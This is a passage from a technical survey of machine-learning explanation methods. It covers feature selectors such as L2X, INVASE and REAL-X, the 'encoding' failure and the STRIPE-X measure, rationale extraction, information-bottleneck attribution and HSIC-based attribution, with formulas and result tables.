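VIBI, which Seojin Bang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a penalty on how much of the input the explanation retains. It maximises I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), where T is the masked input. When β = 0, this is the L2X objective. A larger β favours briefer explanations but can remove information that the prediction depends on. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck, and methods that add noise to a network's internal activations also use it.

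INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced in 2019, lets the number of features vary from input to input. An easy image may need three pixels and a hard one thirty, but L2X has to use the same k for both. In INVASE the selector gives every feature its own probability of being kept, and the objective, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) set out in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, is in essence

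E[log q(y|masked x) − λ × (number of features kept)].

A feature is worth keeping only if it raises the log-probability of the label by more than λ. With λ = 0.2 nats, a feature that raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.86 is barely worth keeping. INVASE also trains a third network that predicts from all the features. It serves only to reduce random variation in the gradient estimates and does not change which selector is best.

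*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) presents AIM, which uses mutual information less directly. Its selector generates masked examples that are informative but varied enough to produce different predictions. A second network fits those predictions by giving each feature a weight for each class. This shows users which words favoured each class, whereas L2X returns one set of words for the whole prediction.

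### When the choice of features gives away the answer

A selector can score well without finding any informative features, a failure called encoding. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and the top-left and bottom-right pixels are the same shade of grey in every image. With k = 1, the selector could keep the top-left pixel whenever the answer is A and the bottom-right pixel whenever it is B. The predictor then receives an image that is zero everywhere except in one corner, and the position of that corner reveals the class. Its predictions are always correct, so they carry one bit of information about the class, the most possible with two equally common classes. But someone who looks at the grey pixel learns nothing about why the image belongs to its class.

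The objective permits encoding because zero-masking reveals S as well as the values in S. The quantity that training raises is therefore

I(S,X_S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X_S;Y|S).

In the example, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero. The variational bound is still valid, but it bounds the sum of the two terms, and an explanation should get its information from the values. With larger selections, the choice of features can encode even more. There are 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches out of 49, so the choice can transmit up to 17.7 bits, while distinguishing between two digits takes only 1 bit.

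The proof about the best selector assumes that P(y|x_S) is the distribution of Y across all inputs that share the values in S. In training, the predictor receives only the sets that the selector picks, so it can instead learn the distribution of Y given both the values and the fact that the selector picked them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) states that L2X has its information-theoretic meaning only if the predictor's output equals the distribution of Y given the kept values alone.

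Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label exactly and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimum of an objective like INVASE's keeps at most one feature per input. The selector then does the classification and encodes the label in its choice of feature. In their MNIST experiment with all ten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel (k = 1).

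They also prove that joint training favours leaving out control-flow features, which determine which other features matter. Troponin, a protein that signals heart injury, could be such a feature when predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If the troponin level is abnormal, a heart scan is the informative test, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can keep the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. The explanation then omits troponin, even though the troponin result is why the scan mattered.

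The original tests of L2X partly protect against a pure position code. Post-hoc accuracy uses the original model, which could not learn a code during the selector's training, and the human readers did not know one either. But the original model was not trained on mostly blank images, so its outputs for them are hard to interpret. Both tests would also miss a selector that predicted the label and then chose words to match it.

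### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which prevents the predictor from learning the selector's code. REAL-X first trains the predictor on inputs in which each feature is kept or dropped by an independent coin toss. It then trains the selector against this predictor, with a penalty on the number of features kept, as in INVASE. In the example with grey corners, the predictor receives each corner equally often for both classes. It therefore gives each class a probability of 0.5 whichever corner the selector keeps, and the code does not improve the prediction.

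EVAL-X applies the same idea to testing. It trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs, gives it the features a method selected, and measures how well it predicts the label. Retraining an evaluator on the selected features would not work, because the evaluator could learn the code from them.

The table shows the MNIST results. BASE-X is a control that trains the selector and predictor jointly, but otherwise uses the same optimisation as REAL-X.

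| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing, so the pixel L2X kept provided almost no evidence of the digit. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training causes most of the loss in accuracy. However, EVAL-X resembles REAL-X's training procedure, which gives REAL-X an advantage in this comparison.

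Coin-toss masks also make very sparse selections hard to evaluate. They keep an average of 392 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, with a standard deviation of 14, so the evaluator hardly ever trains on images with only a few pixels left and has to extrapolate to them. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models for each set of features and found similar results, but training separate models is only feasible when there are few sets.

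REAL-X was also tested without EVAL-X on three synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature. It selected that feature for every input, while L2X did so for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did. These made up as much as 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's. Accuracy under EVAL-X barely reflected the missing control-flow feature, with REAL-X scoring only 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points higher than L2X and INVASE.

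Jethani and colleagues also trained the methods to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to chance for two balanced classes. Two radiologists then ranked the explanations for 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. The methods appeared in random order. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X selects regions a doctor would use, although the test was small, with only two radiologists and one disease.

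Another possible fix is to change what replaces the missing features. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) rewrites L2X as a statistical model in which zero is one of many possible replacements. In the example with grey corners, filling the gaps with realistic pixels would give the predictor an ordinary-looking image with no sign of which corner the selector kept. This approach requires a good generative model of the data, which REAL-X does not need.

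### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives one definition that covers both faults, position codes and missing control-flow features. Let E_v be 1 if the method selects the set v and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, with positive probability, it returns a set v for which the label Y still depends on E_v given the values x_v. Knowing that the method chose these features then gives information about the label beyond what their values give.

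The definition also covers selections that look sensible. For example, a method might establish from "not great" that the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" is negative. It might then display "terrible" because that word is generally a stronger sign of a negative review, even though here it describes the day.

To measure encoding, Puli and colleagues average the information that E_v gives about Y once the values are known, I(E_v;Y|x_v), over the explanations that the method produces. This measure, ENCODE-METER, is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. They subtract a multiple of it from the EVAL-X score, which they define as the expected log-probability of the label given the kept values. The result is STRIPE-X:

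STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER.

One of their examples shows why EVAL-X is not enough on its own. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9, so c is a control-flow feature. Suppose a method keeps a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. This method encodes, because its choice reveals c. The table compares it with three methods that do not encode. Scores are in nats, and α = 20, as in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

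| Features kept | Accuracy from the values | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 | 90% | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 90% | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always a | 70% | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always c | 50% | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

EVAL-X gives its highest score to the explanation that includes c, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if explanations are limited to one feature, that explanation is not available, and EVAL-X scores the encoding method above both methods that do not encode. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding method last. Puli and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough α, STRIPE-X always ranks explanations that encode below those that do not.

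REAL-X has the same weakness, because it optimises much the same score. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature in a similar simulation, it left out the control-flow feature and matched the encoding method on at least 80% of inputs. They also built images from four patches, in which the colour of some patches determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X encoded in this way on the whole dataset when it was restricted to one patch. Its perfect record on the control-flow feature in the earlier tests therefore depended on being allowed to keep every feature that mattered.

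In the accuracy column, the encoding method ties with the full explanation at 90%, and only the log-probability separates them. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited the accuracy version of EVAL-X on film reviews. They took a classifier's label and showed the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the classifier had reached it. Ten such words gave 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X and a hundred gave 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so EVAL-X missed the encoding in both cases. It detected the encoding when only one word was shown, which gave 61.5% accuracy.

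STRIPE-X needs two learned models, one to predict the label from any set of values and another to predict whether the explanation method will select a given set. A large α multiplies errors in the second model, so an honest explanation could score badly.

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to check explanations from Llama 3, a language model. The reviews had the form "My day was … and the movie was …", followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to reverse the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 to give the sentiment towards the film and list every word it had based its choice on. In over 70% of cases it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 from guessing without any features. Explicitly asking for every word was therefore not enough to prevent encoding in this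 test.

### Choosing a rationale in text

Researchers in language processing use a similar pair of networks to build classifiers that give an explanation with each prediction. In Rationalizing Neural Predictions (RNP), which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016, an extractor selects a short passage Z, the rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from Z alone. The two networks are trained together to maximise I(Y;Z), an objective known as the maximum mutual information criterion. Extra terms keep the rationale near a target length and discourage scattered words. Y is the true label rather than another model's output, so the rationale shows which words predict the label in the data.

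RNP is also vulnerable to encoding. Hsia and colleagues point out that an extractor could output a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one, and the predictor would classify perfectly from punctuation.

Even without encoding, the criterion also rewards any words that predict the label, including those with no bearing on it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* with beer reviews labeled by whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. A beer from a good brand tends to look good and taste good, so comments on taste predict the label too. If taste and appearance agree in 80% of reviews and both ratings are balanced, the comments on taste carry 0.278 bits about the label, while comments on neither taste nor appearance carry none.

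Liu and colleagues are concerned with how spurious features affect training, and do not claim that these features usually beat the true ones at the optimum. An extractor that starts on irrelevant words improves its score by moving to either appearance or taste, and it may get stuck on taste, the spurious feature. Earlier methods kept the criterion and added a penalty for spurious features. If the penalty is too weak, moving to taste still improves the score, and if it is too strong, it outweighs the difference between appearance and irrelevant words.

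Their alternative looks at the text that remains. Maximising the remaining discrepancy (MRD) means choosing Z to maximise

KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z)),

where X₋Z is the text without the rationale. If the comments on appearance determine the label, removing those on taste changes nothing as long as the comments on appearance remain. Taste then scores zero, the same as irrelevant words. For a fixed choice of positions, the average of this divergence over the data is the conditional mutual information I(Z;Y|X₋Z), so MRD replaces the information in the rationale with the information that only the rationale supplies.

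Liu and colleagues tested MRD on three datasets of beer reviews and three of hotel reviews, measuring how much the extracted words overlapped with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The table gives F1 scores for rationales of about 10% of the text. F1 combines the share of extracted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that were extracted. Inter_RAT penalises spurious features, NIR injects noise during training, and MCD chooses a rationale that leaves the label as independent as possible of the rest of the text.

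| Dataset | RNP | Inter_RAT | NIR | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 43.5 | 51.1 | 57.2 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 | 40.2 | 23.1 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel, location | 51.4 | 36.4 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel, service | 43.1 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 33.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

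They repeated the tests with rationales of 20% and 30%, and MRD had the highest score in 17 of the 18 settings. Its gain over MCD is usually small, with a median of under 2 points. The gain is 0.1 points on appearance at 30%, and the 10.4-point gain on palate is an exception. The penalty method did worse than plain RNP on five of the six datasets in the table, which fits the argument that penalties are hard to balance. However, its beer scores come from an earlier paper, not a new run.

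With BERT, a larger pretrained language model, MRD scored 54.6 on appearance, compared with 39.0 for the best earlier method, but MRD's score had a standard deviation of 8.8 across runs. MRD scored higher with a smaller network, at 65.7, so a more capable model did not produce better rationales here.

MRD can also miss redundant features and control-flow features. If a review praises a beer's appearance twice and either comment is enough to determine the label, removing only one leaves the label just as predictable, as with the two copies in the logic circuits. The extractor gains only by selecting both, which a tight length limit may prevent. In the example with bits a, b and c, removing a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 leaves nothing that predicts the label, so this selection gets the highest possible MRD value even though it omits c. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR and FRESH, two tests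 that also score an explanation by what remains without it, fail on the same example.

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the criterion but changes the training data, adding edited copies of the texts to break the link between spurious features and the label. In the beer example, each copy would reverse the comments on appearance and the label but leave the comments on taste unchanged. Taste would agree with the label in 80% of the originals and 20% of the copies, or 50% overall, so its mutual information with the label would fall from 0.278 bits to zero. However, making perfect copies requires knowing which words concern appearance, which is what the extractor is supposed to find.

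*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on an argument by Plyler, Green and Chi that imperfect copies can help if they reduce the spurious feature's information about the label by more than they reduce the true feature's. Whether they do depends on the error rate. Suppose that the comments on appearance originally determine the label, giving them one bit of information about it, and that some copies reverse the comments on taste by mistake. If 1 copy in 20 has this error, taste loses almost all of its 0.278 bits and appearance loses 0.17, so the condition holds. If 1 in 4 has it, taste loses 0.26 bits but appearance loses 0.54, so the condition fails.

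## Explaining a decision by adding noise to internal activations

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduces Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which hides information inside the model being explained, whereas L2X and its relatives train a separate network to hide parts of the input. IBA adds noise to the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and looks for the most noise each activation can take while the model still makes its prediction. The activations that must stay free of noise mark the important parts of the image.

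The information bottleneck itself is older. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 2000 as a way to compress an input X into a variable Z that still predicts a label Y. The best Z maximises

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

VIBI applies this objective to a masked input, and IBA applies it to a layer in the middle of a trained network. Suppose one summary Z has 1 bit of information about the label and 5 bits about the input, and another has 0.9 bits and 2 bits. With β = 0.1, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.7. Lowering β to 0.01 changes the scores to 0.95 and 0.88, so the summary that keeps more information about the input now scores higher.

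### The cost of passing an activation

Let R be the activation of one unit in the chosen layer. IBA replaces it with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is normally distributed noise with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ that R has across many images. If λ = 1, the activation passes unchanged, and if λ = 0, only noise passes. Matching the noise to R keeps the values in the range that the later layers normally receive.

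The mutual information I(R;Z) is the average KL divergence from the distribution of Z for a given R to the overall distribution of Z. For a given R, Z is normal with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. Computing the overall distribution would require averaging over every activation the layer can produce, so Schulz and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution Q with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treat the units as independent.

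The KL divergence between two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂ is

ln(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²)/(2s₂²) − ½.

Here s₁ = (1 − λ)σ and s₂ = σ. The means differ by λ(R − μ), which equals λσr if r = (R − μ)/σ is the standardised activation. Every σ then cancels, and the cost of the unit is

½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − λ)] nats.

With λ = 0.5, the information measure for an activation two standard deviations above the mean (r = 2) is ½(0.25 + 1 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. For an average activation (r = 0), it is 0.32 nats. This is above zero because Z stays closer to the mean than pure noise would, which indicates that R is near the mean. For r = 2, the measure falls to 0.03 nats at λ = 0.1, rises to 3.43 nats at λ = 0.9, and grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

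Averaged over images, this cost is an upper bound on the mutual information, because

I(R;Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)),

and the term that IBA drops is never negative. For example, if R really is normal and λ is 0.5 for every image, the average cost is 0.44 nats but the true mutual information is only 0.35. Z then has half the variance that Q assumes. Dependence between units widens the gap. If two units always have the same activation and receive separate noise, their costs add up to 0.89 nats, although together they pass 0.55.

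To choose λ, IBA minimises

cross-entropy + β × (total cost of all units).

The cross-entropy is −ln of the probability that the rest of the network gives the class after receiving Z. Lowering it raises the same variational lower bound that L2X uses, with the network's later layers as the predictor. Because the total is summed over very many units, Schulz and colleagues express β as a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of units. With β = 10/k, the penalty is ten times the average number of nats per unit. An average of 0.1 nats then adds as much to the loss as a fall in the class probability from 1 to 0.37.

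### What "bits per pixel" means

A convolutional layer computes many features, called channels, at each position on a grid. IBA adds up the information, in bits, from all channels at a position and stretches the grid to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to zero.

A score of exactly zero has the clearest meaning. Only noise passes at that position, so the rest of the layer is enough for the prediction. Schulz and colleagues note that the unmodified network may still use the region. For example, if a photograph contains two dogs, the bottleneck may erase one of them even though the network normally responds to both. The guarantee also applies only to positions in the layer, not to pixels, because a unit in a deep layer responds to a whole patch of the image and information about a pixel can get through at a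 neighbouring position.

The score is an upper limit on how much of the activation survived the noise, so a score of three bits for a pixel does not mean that the pixel supplies three bits about the class. A label with 1,000 possible values has at most 10 bits of entropy, while 1,000 pixels at 3 bits each would add up to 3,000. Schulz and colleagues argue that measuring in bits makes it possible to compare images and even models. Such comparisons are only rough, because the number of bits changes with β and with the layer, and the overestimate may differ between models.

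### Fitting the noise to one image or predicting it

Schulz and colleagues set λ in two ways. The per-sample version starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere and adjusts it for a single image in ten steps of gradient descent. Each step runs ten copies of the image with different noise, so a map takes 100 evaluations of the network. Blurring λ slightly prevents a grid pattern that otherwise appears because some layers skip parts of their input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, identifies the need for a separate optimisation for every map as the drawback of the approach.

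The readout version trains a small network in advance to predict λ from the activations at several depths, so a new image needs no optimisation. The network is trained on the whole ImageNet training set, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Unlike the readout version, the per-sample version is given the class it has to preserve, and this affects the model's answers. ResNet-50 classifies 76.0% of images correctly without noise. With β = 10/k, its accuracy is 98.4% under the per-sample version and 66.0% under the readout version. Schulz and colleagues attribute the increase to the noise removing evidence against the correct class. For an image the network originally got wrong, the map therefore explains an answer that the unmodified network did not give.

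They recommend the per-sample version, which scored better in their tests and needs only the mean and variance of each activation. Its maps vary slightly between runs because the noise is random. In *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025) applied IBA to a detector of faked videos. They also preferred the per-sample version and found the readout maps less clear and less consistent.

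### Tests on image classifiers

Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older image classifier, using two main scores. For the degradation score, they ran the deletion test on image tiles, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves. For the box score, they used 11,849 images in which a hand-drawn box around the object covered less than a third of the picture. If the box contained n pixels, they calculated the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it.

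The table gives results for tiles of 14 × 14 pixels and β = 10/k. Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM combines the resulting map with a finer gradient map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes scores back through the network using special rules, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

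| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, per-sample | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| LRP | not run | 0.467 | not run | 0.441 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
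| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

IBA and Guided Grad-CAM score almost the same on degradation. Schulz and colleagues also tuned IBA's settings on this score and ran the other methods with the settings their inventors suggested, which favours IBA. IBA has a much larger lead on the box score, where it beats the best alternative by 0.152 for both networks. However, the box score relies on the assumption that the network uses the object itself, which Petsiuk and colleagues rejected with their example of a car on a road.

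IBA also passed a check on whether its maps depend on the model. When Schulz and colleagues replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, the similarity between the old and new maps fell by about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical. The maps from LRP and guided backpropagation, another rule-based method, stayed similar even after the researchers randomised much of the network.

### Choosing β and the layer

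IBA tolerates some variation in β. On ResNet-50, β = 1/k and β = 10/k gave almost the same degradation scores. At 100/k, the noise also removed evidence for the correct class, and accuracy fell to 42.7%. At 1000/k and above, noise replaced all the activations and the map was uniform.

Choosing the layer is harder. Deep layers have coarse grids, which blur the map when stretched to the size of the image. The layer Schulz and colleagues used in VGG-16, for example, has 28 × 28 positions, each covering 8 × 8 pixels. Early layers have finer grids, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, point out that the normal distribution Q fits them badly. The penalty then overstates the information by more than it does in deep layers, and it removes features the prediction needs. In their example photograph,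 a broom fades from the map as they move the bottleneck towards the input.

Their method, InputIBA, puts the bottleneck on the input itself but uses a deep layer to guide it:

1. It runs ordinary IBA on a deep layer, where Q is a reasonable fit.
2. It trains a generator to find a noisy version of the input that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer as the deep bottleneck does.
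3. It uses this noisy input in place of Q and optimises a mask over the individual pixels.

Zhang and colleagues compared the maps with boxes around the objects in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a score that penalises attribution spread outside the box. InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. An InputIBA map takes 24 seconds to produce on a single graphics card. Grad-CAM did slightly better than IBA and InputIBA in a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels from a set of small photographs and retrained the network, because removing the pixels it chose lowered accuracy the most. Blurring InputIBA's maps closed the gap, so their finer detail did not help in that test.

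InputIBA can also explain networks whose internal positions do not line up with the input, such as recurrent networks, which read words in order and carry information forward. Zhang and colleagues show an example from a recurrent network that classified film reviews. Ordinary IBA gave every word a high score, whereas InputIBA picked out relevant ones.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also mix information between words, but they keep a separate set of activations for each word. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, placed the bottleneck after the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. They deleted the top 11% of words in each text and measured how far the probability of the class fell:

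| Dataset | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Inference, smaller dataset (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

IBA did best on three of the four. All the methods had little effect on news topics, probably because an article contains many words that reveal its topic. On film reviews, the result depended on the layer, and layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores. When β was 10⁻⁶ or less, IBA did about as well as using the raw activations as scores.

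Solopova and colleagues chose the layer whose maps looked clearest, but a clear map is not necessarily faithful. They also asked eight people to mark the most suspicious facial regions in 27 faked videos. The most frequently marked region appeared in the explanation for 63% of the videos with one detector and 41% with the other. Low agreement could mean that the maps are wrong, or that the detectors rely on traces people do not notice.

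In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that a bottleneck in a single layer misses evidence that the model uses in other layers. Their method, CoIBA, inserts bottlenecks that all share the same λ into a range of layers, from layer 4 to layer 12 in the smaller models. They use an upper bound for each layer to extend the guarantee that discarded activations are unnecessary to every layer in the range. They report that this makes the maps more faithful. The user still has to choose the range.

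A bottleneck can also be part of the model from the start. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains vision transformers with bottlenecks on attention, the mechanism that moves information between patches of an image. This limits what information the patches can exchange during training, but it does not explain a model already trained without bottlenecks.

### Matching images with text

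CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and compares them. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) introduces M2IB, a method that preserves the similarity between an image and its caption, because there is no class label for a bottleneck to preserve. M2IB adds noise first to the image and then to the text, preserving each one's similarity to the other.

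They tested M2IB on web images with captions and on chest X-rays with radiologists' descriptions. In one test, they replaced the parts of the X-rays that each method ranked most important with average values, retrained CLIP on the damaged images, and measured its loss on intact ones. The loss rose by 38.7% with M2IB and by 25.5% with the next best method. M2IB did less well on text. When they kept only the half of the words ranked most important in the X-ray descriptions, the similarity to the image increased for 57.2% of pairs with RISE and 35.5% with M2IB. A short text has few possible masks, so RISE can try a large share of them. However, RISE took 7.8 seconds per pair, while M2IB took 1.2.

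Wang and colleagues also found that M2IB is sensitive to β, the choice of layer and the variance of the noise. It sometimes highlighted only part of an object, such as a bridge. Reducing β enlarged the highlighted area, but there is no independent way to tell how large that area should be.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, criticise M2IB and IBA for their randomness and their dependence on β. They add that a KL divergence is never negative, so the scores cannot show evidence against a match. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the text is about a dog. Their alternative, NIB, has neither noise nor β. It multiplies all the activations z in a layer by one number λ, raises λ from 0 to 1, and adds up each activation's effect on the similarity S:

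score of z_j = ∫₀¹ z_j × ∂S/∂(λz_j) dλ.

The scores add up to the difference in S between λ = 1 and λ = 0. If S were 3z₁ − z₂ and both activations were 1, the scores would be 3 and −1.

Scaling the activations z by λ without adding noise is essentially integrated gradients applied to an internal layer, and it is doubtful whether this still measures information. Dividing λz by λ recovers z, so shrinking the activations discards no information until λ reaches zero. The scores are therefore in units of similarity, not bits.

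Zhu and colleagues kept only the highlighted parts of each text or image and measured how much the similarity between the text and the image fell. A smaller drop is better. On three datasets, the drop for text was 0.27 to 0.46 with NIB and 1.71 to 2.60 with M2IB. For images, NIB's advantage was smaller. The drop was 0.94 with NIB and 1.12 with M2IB on web images, and 1.45 with NIB and 1.47 with M2IB on Flickr8k, another set of captioned photographs. NIB was also two to three times as fast as M2IB.

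Even without β, the results still depend on other settings. On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found a smaller drop for text with layer 9 than with layer 3 (0.42 compared with 2.37), but a smaller drop for images with layer 3 (0.69 compared with 0.90). The number of steps used to approximate the integral also matters. On Flickr8k, the drop for text rose from 0.38 with 5 steps to 0.83 with 20, so a finer approximation made the result worse.

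## Explaining a decision by the dependence between masks and output

Information bottleneck attribution needs access to a network's internal activations. HSIC attribution, which Novello and colleagues introduced, needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model that someone else runs behind an interface.

### From random masks to a map

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid and draw p random masks. Each mask has one bit per patch, M_i, which is 1 if the patch stays and 0 if black replaces it. Both values have probability ½.
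2. Run the model on the p masked images and record its score for the class each time.
3. For each of the 49 patches, compute HSIC between the p values of M_i and the p outputs, using the kernel-matrix estimator.
4. Give each patch its HSIC value and interpolate between patches to get a smooth map at the size of the image.

The same p runs serve all 49 patches, and calculating HSIC takes far less time than running the network. Novello and colleagues draw the masks by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the possible combinations more evenly than independent draws. They use a Gaussian kernel for the outputs and set its bandwidth to the median output.

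This is a form of global sensitivity analysis, which studies how a system's output responds when all its inputs vary at once. Scientists have applied it to physical models since the 1970s. Its best-known measure is the Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that one input accounts for:

S_i = Var(E[y|M_i]) / Var(y).

A second version, the total index, adds the variance that an input accounts for jointly with other inputs. Fel and colleagues applied Sobol indices to image masks in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021).

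The index S_i detects only changes in the average output, whereas HSIC with a Gaussian kernel detects any change in the output's distribution. Suppose the output is always 0.5 when a patch is visible, but 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability when it is hidden. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so S_i is zero, while HSIC is positive.

HSIC also needs fewer runs of the model than Sobol indices do. To reach an estimation error of order 1/√p, HSIC takes p runs, while an efficient design for Sobol indices takes p(d + 2), where d is the number of patches. With 49 patches, Sobol indices take 51 times as many runs, or 38,964 instead of 764. The practical saving can be smaller, because the formula covers only how the errors shrink, not their actual size, and the two measures estimate different quantities.

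*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares Sobol and HSIC attribution for explaining how two models, ImageBind and LanguageBind, classified sound recordings. Sobol used 2,112 runs per recording and HSIC used 500. On ImageBind, the deletion scores were 0.088 for Sobol and 0.089 for HSIC, and the insertion scores were 0.143 and 0.142. On LanguageBind, HSIC was slightly better on both. HSIC therefore matched Sobol with about a quarter of the runs, a large reduction but far less than a factor of 51.

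### Separating single patches from pairs

Some patches matter mainly in combination. Novello and colleagues measure this with an interaction score, which is the HSIC between the output and two mask bits together minus the HSIC between the output and each bit alone.

With an ordinary kernel, subtracting the individual scores from the pair's score can indicate an interaction where none exists. Suppose the output is 1 when patch 1 is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and patch 2 has no effect. Let every kernel equal 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise. Patch 1 then scores 1/4 and patch 2 scores 0, but the pair scores only 1/8, because two masks count as similar only if they agree on both patches. The interaction score is therefore 1/8 − 1/4 − 0 = −1/8.

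Da Veiga's *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) sets out a way to divide HSIC among subsets of the inputs without this error. It requires a special kernel, and Novello and colleagues prove that for mask bits with probability ½ one can use

k₀(x,x′) = δ(x = x′) − ½,

where δ is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they differ. The kernel k₀ is +½ for two masks that agree on a patch and −½ for two that disagree, so it averages zero over random masks. The kernel for two patches is

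(1 + k₀(x₁,x₁′))(1 + k₀(x₂,x₂′)) = 1 + k₀(x₁,x₁′) + k₀(x₂,x₂′) + k₀(x₁,x₁′)k₀(x₂,x₂′).

The constant adds nothing to HSIC. The next two terms give the scores of the individual patches, and the product gives their interaction. In the example, the pair's score is now 1/4, which comes entirely from patch 1, and the interaction is zero.

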